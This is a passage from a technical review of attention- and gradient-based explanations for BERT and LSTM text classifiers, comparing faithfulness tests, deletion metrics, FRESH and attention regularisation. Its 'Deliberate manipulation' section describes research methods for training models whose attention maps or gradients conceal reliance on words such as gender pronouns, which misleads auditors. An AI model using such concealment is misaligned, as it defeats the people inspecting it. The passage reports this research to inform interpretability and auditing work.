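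Eye movements are a separate reference from highlights, not a more accurate version of them. A word score could match dwell times well but highlights badly, or the reverse, so a ranking of attention and gradients against one may not hold for the other.

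## Tests of whether the extracted words drive the prediction

To test whether the classifier used the extracted words, researchers have to change either the attention weights alone or the text, then observe the output. Agreement with the words people chose isn't enough to establish this. Experiments on the weights started the dispute over attention as explanation, but they mostly used recurrent networks, not BERT.

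### Replacing the attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of word importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (the task behind e-SNLI). Their main model was a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and passes one vector per word to a single attention layer. They also used an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's embedding separately, so a word's vector contains no information from the words around it.

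To measure agreement, they compared each text's attention ranking with two others. The first ranked words by the size of the output's derivative with respect to each word's entry in the vocabulary, which equals unsigned gradient × input. The second ranked them by how much the output changed when each word was left out on its own. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs. For datasets with two labels, the table gives the figures for the label coded 0.

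| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

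With the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than attention did with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Attention agreed with both much better in the averaging encoder, because nothing mixes the words before the attention layer. A word can then affect the output only through its own vector and weight. After a BiLSTM, a word also acts through its neighbours' vectors, so its attention weight reflects only part of its influence.

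Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including pairs in which neither word matters to the prediction. Most pairs are probably like this in the IMDb reviews, which average 179 words. A rationale includes only the top-ranked words, so a low τ doesn't prove that attention and gradients would extract different rationales.

For the question of whether different weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights at random among the words. They then searched for the weights $\tilde\alpha$ that differ most from the original $\alpha$ while keeping the output $\hat y$ within a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

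$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon .$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between two sets of weights. TVD is half the total change in the label probabilities.

In one negative film review, the model attended most to "waste" and output 0.01, where 0 means negative. Jain and Wallace searched for other attention weights and found a set that favoured "was" and still gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the review's attention weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map of either set of weights is misleading. They found such alternative weights very often with the BiLSTM, and random shuffling often made little difference.

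The one-head model suggests why shuffling the weights can barely change a prediction. If every word contributes the same amount per unit of attention, say $u_j = 2$, the output is 2 whatever the weights are. A BiLSTM can come close to this because each word's vector may carry the meaning of the whole sentence. Shuffling then shows that the weights hardly affected the prediction, but the model may still have used the word "waste", because every vector in the sentence may have carried information about it to the output. Either way, the weights are a poor guide to which input words affected the prediction.

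### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself, ignoring any earlier mixing. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating. Most encoded the text with a recurrent network or with convolutions, which mix each word only with its close neighbours.

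Serrano and Smith first erased a single attention weight in recurrent models whose final layer attends to sentences. In 8 to 12% of the texts, erasing the highest weight changed the decision and erasing a random one did not. In 84 to 90%, neither changed it, even though these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. They attribute this partly to redundancy, since several sentences may each reveal the topic. When erasing the random weight had the larger effect, that weight was usually close to the highest one. But even when two weights differed by 0.4, erasing one often had almost the same effect as erasing the other.

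They then erased attention weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention weight often needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often needed fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts.

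For example, in the three-word text "It recieves data", attention ranks "It" first, so the label changes only at the second erasure, when "recieves" is also removed. The gradient with respect to the weights is $u = (0, 2, -1)$, which ranks "recieves" first, so the label changes after one erasure.

The result doesn't show that the gradient norm or gradient × input would beat attention, because both use the input embeddings and this gradient does not. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe one, which is a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace's.

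### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights directly, without changing the parameters that compute them, and had searched for new weights separately for each text. A single model that produces all of those alternative weights may not exist.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete model to match the original model's predictions while attending to different words. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the learned alternatives performed less reliably than the original weights, and concludes that Jain and Wallace had not proved attention unfit for explanation. This is far from proving that attention is fit for explanation, a limit Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge with the double negative in their reply's title.

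The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method produced different attention for text classification but not for question answering or natural language inference. In those tasks, the model has to find the part of a text that is relevant to a question or a second sentence, so it may have less freedom to attend elsewhere. The failure to produce different attention is weak evidence of this, though, because training can fail for other reasons.

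These results are hard to carry over to BERT because the recurrent models had only one attention layer, or one for words and one for sentences, while BERT has a stack of them. Nobody in the original dispute showed the effect of replacing the last-layer [CLS] attention in a fine-tuned BERT, and Jain and Wallace limited their warning to recurrent models.

### Deleting words in ERASER

Deletion tests change only the text, so they avoid the argument about which attention weights a model could have produced. DeYoung and colleagues ran them on the same BERT and LSTM models they had used to compare attention and gradients with human highlights. Higher comprehensiveness scores and lower sufficiency scores are better.

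| Dataset | Measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | Comprehensiveness | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
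| CoS-E | Comprehensiveness | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Gradients have higher comprehensiveness than attention on every dataset. On FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, deleting the words with the most attention lowers the model's confidence by at most 0.008 more than deleting random words, while deleting the words with the highest gradient scores lowers it by 0.025 to 0.052 more. Both methods clearly beat random deletion only on Movie Reviews, where their scores are close.

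On sufficiency, by contrast, attention scores better than the gradient on four of the five datasets, though never by more than 0.015, and on FEVER it only equals the random scores. On e-SNLI the gradient is better by 0.111, and keeping the words with the most attention preserves the prediction less well than keeping random words. The table has no margins of error. It supports the claim that gradients find more of the words whose removal hurts the prediction, but it shows no clear winner when the model sees only the extracted words.

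LIME beats both methods on both measures in every case, and its lead over the gradient in comprehensiveness is always at least twice the gradient's lead over attention. LIME has a built-in advantage because it calculates its scores from the model's outputs on texts with words removed, which is very close to the test. Even so, someone who cares mainly about these two measures and can spare the extra computation has little reason to choose attention or gradients.

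### Unnatural inputs

Shortened texts read oddly, which can distort both measures. After a deletion, confidence may drop partly because the remaining text is odd, and a model that stays confident on a few words may just be overconfident about fragments.

Vafa and colleagues demonstrated the problem on an artificial language. Each text has 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign, and then whichever digit occurred more often. A model given only a single 1 should assign a probability of about 0.60 to 1 being in the majority. But the predictions of a model trained only on complete texts did not reflect this uncertainty when it was given fragments. A sufficiency test on such a model could make a nearly worthless rationale look excellent. GPT-2 also behaved strangely when given only the word "the" from somewhere other than the start of a text. Its top prediction for the next word was another "the".

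They therefore also trained on incomplete texts, made by dropping random words. Choosing uniformly among all subsets would nearly always leave about half of the words, so they varied the number they kept. A short round of this fine-tuning stopped GPT-2's repetition and did not hurt its predictions on complete texts. The models they trained predict the next token, but a BERT classifier can be trained the same way. However, the deletion test then applies to the newly tuned model, so the results are relevant only if the developer puts that model into use.

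Another option is to retrain the model at each level of deletion, as the ROAR benchmark does. DeYoung and colleagues mention ROAR but reuse the existing model for all their deletions. Retraining makes the shortened texts familiar to the model, but it also lets the new model learn to use words that the original model ignored. The test then measures how much information remains in the text rather than what the original model relied on.

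Less drastic precautions leave the model unchanged. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights after each erasure because the combined vector would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. Others replace words with [MASK] instead of deleting them so that the other words keep their positions, but BERT usually doesn't see [MASK] during fine-tuning.

Comparing with random deletions also helps, since these produce odd texts too. It can't remove the problem completely, because some deletions are odder than others. Removing a verb usually damages a sentence more than removing a comma, so a method that favours verbs may get a higher comprehensiveness score even if the classifier doesn't depend on them.

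The objection to unnatural inputs resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to unnatural attention weights. In both cases, the experimenter puts the network in a state its training never covered and then interprets the output as if it were normal.

### Training a new model on the extracted words

Jain and colleagues avoided fragments that the classifier had never learned to read by training a new classifier on nothing else. Their method, called FRESH, works in three steps:

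1. Train a BERT-style model on the full texts and compute a score for each word, from its attention weights or its gradients.
2. Keep the top words or the best span, and throw away the rest of each text.
3. Train a separate BERT-style classifier on these extracts and test it on extracts from new texts.

The second classifier receives only the extracted words, so the discarded words can't affect its predictions, which is why Jain and colleagues call the rationales faithful by construction. When a dataset had human rationales, they matched the share of words kept to the average length of those rationales. Otherwise, they kept 20% of the words. The table gives the macro F1 (the average of the labels' F1 scores) when they kept the top $k$ words.

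| Dataset | Share of words kept | [CLS] attention | Gradient | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 10% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Attention beats the gradient on four datasets, but two of these wins are less secure than the others. On SST and AG News, attention's worst training run beat the gradient's best. On Evidence Inference, attention's lead shrinks to 0.01 when unbroken spans are extracted instead of single words. On Movie Reviews, the gradient leads by 0.01 with spans, so the two methods are effectively tied. The gradient wins on MultiRC, where its worst run beat attention's best.

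Some of these tasks are also easy with almost any extract. In a separate test with 100 film reviews, people who saw a random unbroken span of each review got 84% of the labels right. Accuracy was 92% with the best spans from FRESH and 99% with human rationales. A 20% extract of a typical SST sentence contains only three or four words, so a poor choice of words is much more likely to reduce accuracy. Attention's large lead on SST is the best evidence in this study that it picks out informative words.

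However, words that help a new classifier predict the label may not have driven the original classifier's prediction. Suppose the first classifier is the one that relies only on the phrase "previous sections", while the word scores pick out misspellings. The second classifier would learn that misspellings call for editing and might do very well. The scores would then do well on FRESH, even though the first classifier did not use spelling. Jain and colleagues state that the scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, and they claim faithfulness only for the second.

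The extracts can also carry the label in a way unrelated to their meaning. If a scoring method kept only the commas of positive reviews and only the full stops of negative ones, a new classifier would learn to predict the label perfectly from rationales that no reader would accept. Nothing suggests that attention or gradients do this on SST, but both depend on a model that has already predicted the label, so part of the second classifier's success could come from which words were selected rather than what they mean.

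Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH guarantees which words the second classifier saw, but doesn't explain why the first stage chose them or how the second classifier used them. That guarantee may be enough for a user who is free to deploy the second classifier, and the results favour attention for short texts. But if a user has to explain a classifier already in use, the F1 scores in the table don't measure whether the extracted words drive its predictions.

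### Newer comparisons on BERT and DeBERTa

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) later tested [CLS] attention on fine-tuned BERT models without an LSTM on top. They averaged the attention weights from [CLS] over all layers and heads. They compared this average with a score that multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, counting negative gradients as zero. They also ran SHAP, which estimates the same kind of average effect as Shapley sampling.

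The scores were tested by replacing words with mask tokens. The F1 in the table measures how often the model kept its original prediction when it was given only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores.

| Dataset | Measure | [CLS] attention | Attention × gradient | SHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | F1 | 0.735 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.630 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.134 | 0.227 | 0.219 | 0.070 |
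| | Sufficiency | 0.221 | 0.153 | 0.149 | 0.279 |
| IMDb | F1 | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.859 | 0.570 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.133 | 0.236 | 0.178 | 0.039 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.237 | 0.208 | 0.179 | 0.302 |
| AG News | F1 | 0.897 | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.746 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.087 | 0.144 | 0.163 | 0.020 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.170 | 0.160 | 0.296 |

Pure attention comes last among the three methods on every measure, but it beats random scores on all of them. Its margin over random scores in comprehensiveness is about half that of attention × gradient. In ERASER, however, attention barely beat random deletion on three of the five datasets. The difference may come from reading BERT's own attention instead of an added layer's, from the choice of datasets, or from masking words instead of deleting them. The comprehensiveness figures are not comparable between the two studies because Eggen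 and colleagues averaged over different shares of deleted words.

The methods that Eggen and colleagues call gradient-based all include the attention weights. They did not test the gradient norm, gradient × input or integrated gradients, so their results show that attention alone leaves out something that matters to the output, but not that gradient saliency is better. They also point out that they measured only effects on the output, while attention weights largely describe relations between tokens. That may be a fair defence of attention as a tool for studying a network's inner workings, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which words led to a particular label.

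The newest comparison, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026), applied five methods to one correctly classified abstract from each of five medical categories. The methods included gradient × input and attention × gradient, but not attention alone. The paper measured how far the methods' top 20 tokens overlapped. It did not test faithfulness directly, and left comprehensiveness and sufficiency to future work.

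One of the other three methods was occlusion, which is itself a small deletion test. The intersection over union with occlusion's top 20 tokens averaged 0.29 for gradient × input and 0.28 for attention × gradient, so each method shared about 9 of its 20 tokens with occlusion. Five abstracts are too few to tell whether either method follows the model more closely than the other.

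## Experiments that train a model to change its attention

Deletion tests change the input to a fixed classifier, but researchers can also retrain the classifier so that its attention falls on the words people marked. If attention then matches their choices much more closely but the model still relies on the same words as before, such a match is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The method is called attention regularisation. It adds a second loss to the usual classification loss:

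$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} (\alpha_j - h_j)^2 ,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention from [CLS] to token $j$, $h_j$ is a target taken from the human rationale, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. This version uses squared error, but other distances work too. In "Thier method recieves noisy data", one could give each misspelling a target of 0.5 and the other words 0. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, use a milder target, the softmax of ones and zeros, which gives each misspelling 0.32 and each other word 0.12.

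Most people who regularise attention do so to improve the classifier rather than to get better explanations. They hope a model trained to attend to the right words will classify unfamiliar texts more accurately.

### Accuracy gains that random words also produce

Joshi and colleagues compared attention with gradient × input as the score to regularise. They trained BigBird, a relative of RoBERTa for long texts, on film-review sentences (SST) or on e-SNLI, and also tested it on other datasets. Neither score significantly improved results on the dataset used for training, but both helped on the other datasets. With absolute error as the loss, accuracy on full film reviews rose from 89.8% to 96.2% with attention and to 95.5% with gradient × input.

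Attention was more reliable than gradients for sentiment classification. Across six losses, accuracy on the film reviews stayed between 94.8% and 96.7% with attention but ranged from 84.5% to 95.5% with gradients. On MNLI, a second inference dataset, gradients did better than attention with five of the six losses.

These figures are averages of three training runs. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran a similar sentiment experiment 15 times per setting, and the gains on film reviews were much smaller. Macro F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 with attention and to only 91.1 with gradient × input. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly.

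Herrewijnen and colleagues tested whether the human rationales were responsible. As a control, they pulled attention towards the same number of randomly chosen tokens, avoiding the marked words where possible. They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa for sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, regularising the last layer's [CLS] attention averaged over heads. The table gives macro F1 for BERT trained on 500 film reviews and tested on new film reviews and on Yelp reviews of local businesses. Without regularisation, BERT scored 0.74 on the film reviews and 0.53 on the Yelp reviews.

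| Loss | Film reviews, human | Film reviews, random | Yelp, human | Yelp, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| KL divergence (a distance between two sets of shares) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Attention mass (penalises attention outside the rationale) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Order loss (penalises ranking an unmarked word above a marked one) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

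Averaged over the five losses, regularising with human rationales scored only 0.02 higher than regularising with random tokens on each test set. The gain over no regularisation is far larger, but may be partly due to chance, since the three unregularised runs on film reviews had a standard deviation of 0.16. With all 1,472 training reviews, BERT reached 0.92 without regularisation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think the extra loss acts as noise that keeps the model from memorising its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that the models could fit them only by memorising. Unregularised BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The regularised models did not overfit, and their loss curves were similar with human and random targets. Better accuracy after attention regularisation therefore does not prove that a model has learned to use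 the words people marked.

### Whether other word scores move with attention

SHAP perturbs the input and doesn't use the attention weights, so it is an independent check. Herrewijnen and colleagues applied it to 100 test texts per model, or 21 for the small stance dataset. The table gives the AUC against human rationales, where chance is 0.5. The models were trained on the full training sets with the squared-error loss.

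| Model and dataset | Score | No regularisation | Human rationales | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST | [CLS] attention | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | SHAP | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| BERT, film reviews | [CLS] attention | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| | SHAP | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeBERTa, hate speech | [CLS] attention | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| | SHAP | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

On SST, attention's agreement with human rationales rises by 0.28, while SHAP's falls slightly. The film reviews are a poor test because training hardly changed the attention. On hate speech, SHAP's agreement improves, but it improves almost as much after training attention on random tokens, which lowered attention's own agreement to chance. Training changed something about the model there, but the human rationales can't explain the improvement.

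Some of the paper's other tables look faulty. The BERT results for SST and hate speech are identical. They probably belong to SST, because their F1 reaches 0.92, while DeBERTa's never exceeded 0.74 on hate speech. For DeBERTa on SST and stance detection, the SHAP figures with human and random targets match to two decimals in all 35 comparisons, which is implausible for separately trained models.

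Ferreira and colleagues found the same separation with other methods. Besides gradient × input and rollout, they used ALTI and DecompX, which trace the input tokens' contributions through the layers. They also tried a stricter kind of training that forces the second loss close to its lowest achievable value, whatever the cost in accuracy:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b .$$

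Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ measures the distance between the human rationale and whichever score is being regularised. The first five columns of results give AUC on SST, and the last gives macro F1 on SST's test set.

| Regularised score | Attention | Gradient × input | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.356 | 0.507 | 0.279 | 0.590 | 0.585 | 94.4 |
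| Attention | 0.786 | 0.506 | 0.279 | 0.645 | 0.584 | 94.3 |
| Gradient × input | 0.446 | 0.538 | 0.276 | 0.617 | 0.580 | 94.1 |
| Attention, forced | 0.876 | 0.515 | 0.282 | 0.683 | 0.576 | 94.5 |
| Gradient × input, forced | 0.639 | 0.815 | 0.429 | 0.748 | 0.613 | 91.6 |
| Rollout, forced | 0.632 | 0.676 | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.769 | 91.1 |

Ordinary regularisation raises attention's agreement with people from well below chance to 0.786. Among the other methods, only ALTI changes noticeably, while gradient × input, rollout and DecompX stay the same. When Ferreira and colleagues examined attention layer by layer, they found that agreement had improved only in the top layer, which was the one they had regularised. A model can easily satisfy this loss because information can still reach [CLS] through the earlier layers.

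Gradient × input depends on the whole computation, so it is harder to change through training. Under ordinary regularisation, its AUC rose by only 0.03. Forcing it to 0.815 also changed every other score, but macro F1 fell by almost 3 points on SST and by 15 on full film reviews, where the runs varied widely. This is an advantage for gradients, because raising their agreement with people required changes elsewhere in the model.

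The advantage is limited, though, because most of the gain in gradient × input doesn't appear in DecompX either. Forced training raised gradient × input by 0.31 and DecompX by only 0.03. When Ferreira and colleagues forced rollout up instead, DecompX rose by 0.18. Nobody knows which of these scores is closest to the truth, so a gap between two of them doesn't show which one is wrong.

How well a run agreed with human rationales had no clear relationship to how well it did on unfamiliar reviews. The models that seemed to rely most on the marked words did worse.

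### The exception: a planted false cue

Human rationales did beat random tokens when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and altered the punctuation in some of them. They changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in negative ones. A model could then classify those reviews correctly from the punctuation alone.

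The models were tested on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the cue flipped, so that positive reviews were full of question marks. The table gives macro F1 for BERT trained with the squared-error loss.

| Training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | No regularisation | Human rationales | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | Cue flipped | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
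| 50% | Unmodified | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| | Cue flipped | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Unmodified | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| | Cue flipped | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When 75% of the training reviews contain the cue, using a squared-error loss to train attention toward human rationales raises F1 on unmodified texts from 0.55 to 0.83, while training it toward random tokens barely helps. Human rationales also beat random tokens by 0.05 to 0.35 under three of the other four losses. Under the fourth, the order loss, random tokens do just as well (0.77 against 0.76).

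But BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time the punctuation contradicted the text, as its F1 of 0.01 on the flipped reviews shows. With regularisation, BERT seems to have learned more about the words of a review, which it used when the punctuation was no help. Without regularisation, it may have learned little from the altered reviews except the shortcut. That would have left only 125 of the 500 reviews to learn from, and BERT trained on 100 ordinary reviews scored 0.57, close to the 0.55 it scored without regularisation.

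DeBERTa was less vulnerable to the shortcut and scored 0.88 on unmodified reviews without regularisation, even with the cue in 75% of its training texts. With absolute error, human rationales raised its F1 on flipped reviews from 0.05 to 0.37, compared with 0.20 for random tokens. But the standard deviation over three runs was 0.24. Its squared-error results can't be used because the averages for human and random targets are identical throughout.

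BERT's behaviour on unmodified reviews clearly changed in the 75% condition, but SHAP's AUC barely did, going from 0.54 without regularisation to 0.55 with human rationales. Attention's AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.69. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP may have missed a subtle change.

SHAP may have shown little change because AUC depends only on the order of the words, so it stays the same if the model gives more weight to words that already ranked high. The choice of texts may also explain the result. The paper describes the SHAP sample only as random instances from the test set. If those reviews contained the planted punctuation, little change is the correct result, because the punctuation still decided their labels.

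Attention to the marked words rose in the one case where behaviour improved, but the rise can't be taken as evidence of the improvement. The loss increases attention to those words whether or not the model's use of them changes, and on SST attention rose by 0.28 while F1 rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. SHAP may therefore be too insensitive to small changes, whereas regularised attention would look better either way.

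### Overlap with cancer specialists' rationales

Training can also make attention agree better with experts without a loss term on the attention weights. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer for long medical texts to identify from a pathology report where a cancer began. For 2,446 test reports, they measured how much the words with the most attention overlapped with passages that specialists had highlighted. They took the attention from additional layers on top of the transformer, as in ERASER, not from [CLS].

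Adding 96,679 highlighted passages to the training data as separate short texts produced the highest overlap. The same number of ordinary reports produced similar overlap for attention to single tokens, but less for attention to phrases. The ordinary reports also improved accuracy more, so most of the benefit for single tokens may come from having more data.

In a comparison that bears more directly on faithfulness, Metzner and colleagues removed the specialists' highlighted passages, about 4% of the words, from the training reports. A model trained on these shortened reports was as accurate on complete reports as one trained on full text (0.900 for both), and its attention overlapped with the specialists' passages to a similar degree, probably because reports repeat the important terms elsewhere. A model can therefore attend to the specialists' passage even when it could have reached the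 same diagnosis from the rest of the report.

### Deliberate manipulation

Regularisation changes attention openly, but the same kind of loss can also conceal what a model uses. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set $I$ of words that a model should not appear to use, such as "he" and "she", and penalised attention to them:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Big).$$

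Their clearest case uses Wikipedia biographies that they labelled female or male by pronouns alone. A simple model with attention directly over the word embeddings had 100% accuracy and gave 99.2% of its attention to gender words. After training with the penalty, it gave them 0.8% of its attention, and its accuracy was still 99.2%. Without those words its accuracy was only 66.8%, so it must still have depended on them.

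When a model can't pass the information through neighbouring words, it tends to make the vectors of the penalised words longer, which offsets their small weights. In the one-head model, a word with a weight of 0.008 and $u = 100$ still adds 0.8 to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of the weighted vector, which might reveal this.

Pruthi and colleagues also applied the penalty to BERT, using either the average over heads or the largest weight in any head, the latter in case an auditor inspects the heads one by one. Across most tasks and models, attention to the penalised words dropped sharply while accuracy fell little. Accuracy can fall much more when those words contain all the evidence. For film-review sentences followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, penalising attention to the review reduced the simple model's accuracy from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing.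 In a human study, the altered heat maps led participants to believe that a biased occupation classifier ignored gender.

Gradients can be manipulated too. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a classifier with a second network that dominates the gradients but leaves the predictions unchanged. They could make the gradients highlight irrelevant words such as "the" and "of" in text classification, natural language inference and question answering. This is possible because a function can have small values but a steep slope. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(1{,}000{,}000\,x)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1,000.

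Both manipulations prove that misleading models can exist, but not that ordinary fine-tuning produces them. Stevens and Su's training, for instance, did not reward attention for matching the editors. A developer who trains a model this way has little reason to suspect manipulation, but an auditor who receives a finished model from someone else can't rule it out by looking at either score.

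## Scores that combine attention with gradients

An attention weight measures how much a head takes from a token, but not whether the output depends on it. The gradient of the output with respect to that weight measures how much the output would change if the weight increased slightly. Several research groups have therefore multiplied attention by a gradient.

### Multiplying a weight by its own gradient

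Let $\alpha_j^{(\ell,h)}$ be the attention weight from [CLS] to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. With $L$ layers and $H$ heads, the basic score is

$$\mathrm{score}_j = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_j^{(\ell,h)} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_j^{(\ell,h)}} .$$

Multiplying attention weights by their gradients before averaging across heads ensures that a head with large weights but no effect on the output adds nothing to the score. Some researchers use only the last layer. They may also keep negative gradients, set them to zero so that only support for the label counts, or take their magnitude.

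In the three-word text "It recieves data", the derivative with respect to $\alpha_j$ is $u_j$, so the signed scores are (0, 0.6, −0.1), the same as with Ali and colleagues' method. "Recieves" ranks first instead of "It".

This score also has a zero-point problem. Adding 3 to every $u_j$ and subtracting 3 from the final output changes neither the output nor the results of deleting words, because the weights add up to one. But the scores become (1.8, 1.5, 0.2), which puts "It" first again. Shifting by 3 in the other direction makes every derivative negative, so a method that sets negative gradients to zero would give every word a score of zero. Such shifts are possible in BERT because its value vectors include a constant, $b^V$, which one could move to a later step without changing any prediction.

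The derivative with respect to $s_j$, the relevance score before the softmax, avoids the problem. It equals $\alpha_j(u_j - f)$, or (−0.30, 0.45, −0.15), and ranks the words by how far the output falls when each is deleted. None of the studies below tests it.

### Grad-SAM

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, set negative gradients to zero and use the attention from every token, not only from [CLS]. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in a text of $N$ tokens, the score is

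$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHN} \sum_{\ell,h,i} A_{ij}^{(\ell,h)} \max\!\Big(0, \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}}\Big).$$

The gradient shows which attention weights can affect the label. In the last layer, only the [CLS] vector reaches the classifier, so the gradient is zero for attention from every other token. In earlier layers, attention between two ordinary words can still affect the label.

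Barkan and colleagues found that many attention weights were close to zero but had negative gradients, and that together these weights could cancel the few that mattered. Suppose a word receives one weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 1, and a hundred weights of 0.01 with gradients of −0.6. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding the results gives −0.1, or 0.5 if the negative gradients are left out.

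The table gives results from two tests on fine-tuned BERT. The F1 columns show how well the model classified texts from only the top 20% of their words (30% for IMDb). The other columns show the average drop in accuracy when the top words were masked instead, so higher is better in every column.

| Score | F1, AG News | F1, IMDb | Drop, SST | Drop, AG News | Drop, IMDb | Drop, MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
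| Input gradient | 0.863 | 0.933 | 0.160 | 0.101 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| [CLS] attention | 0.911 | 0.941 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Attention from all tokens | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| Attention × gradient, signed | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.152 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 0.103 |
| Positive gradients alone | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.179 | 0.132 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.195 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.122 |

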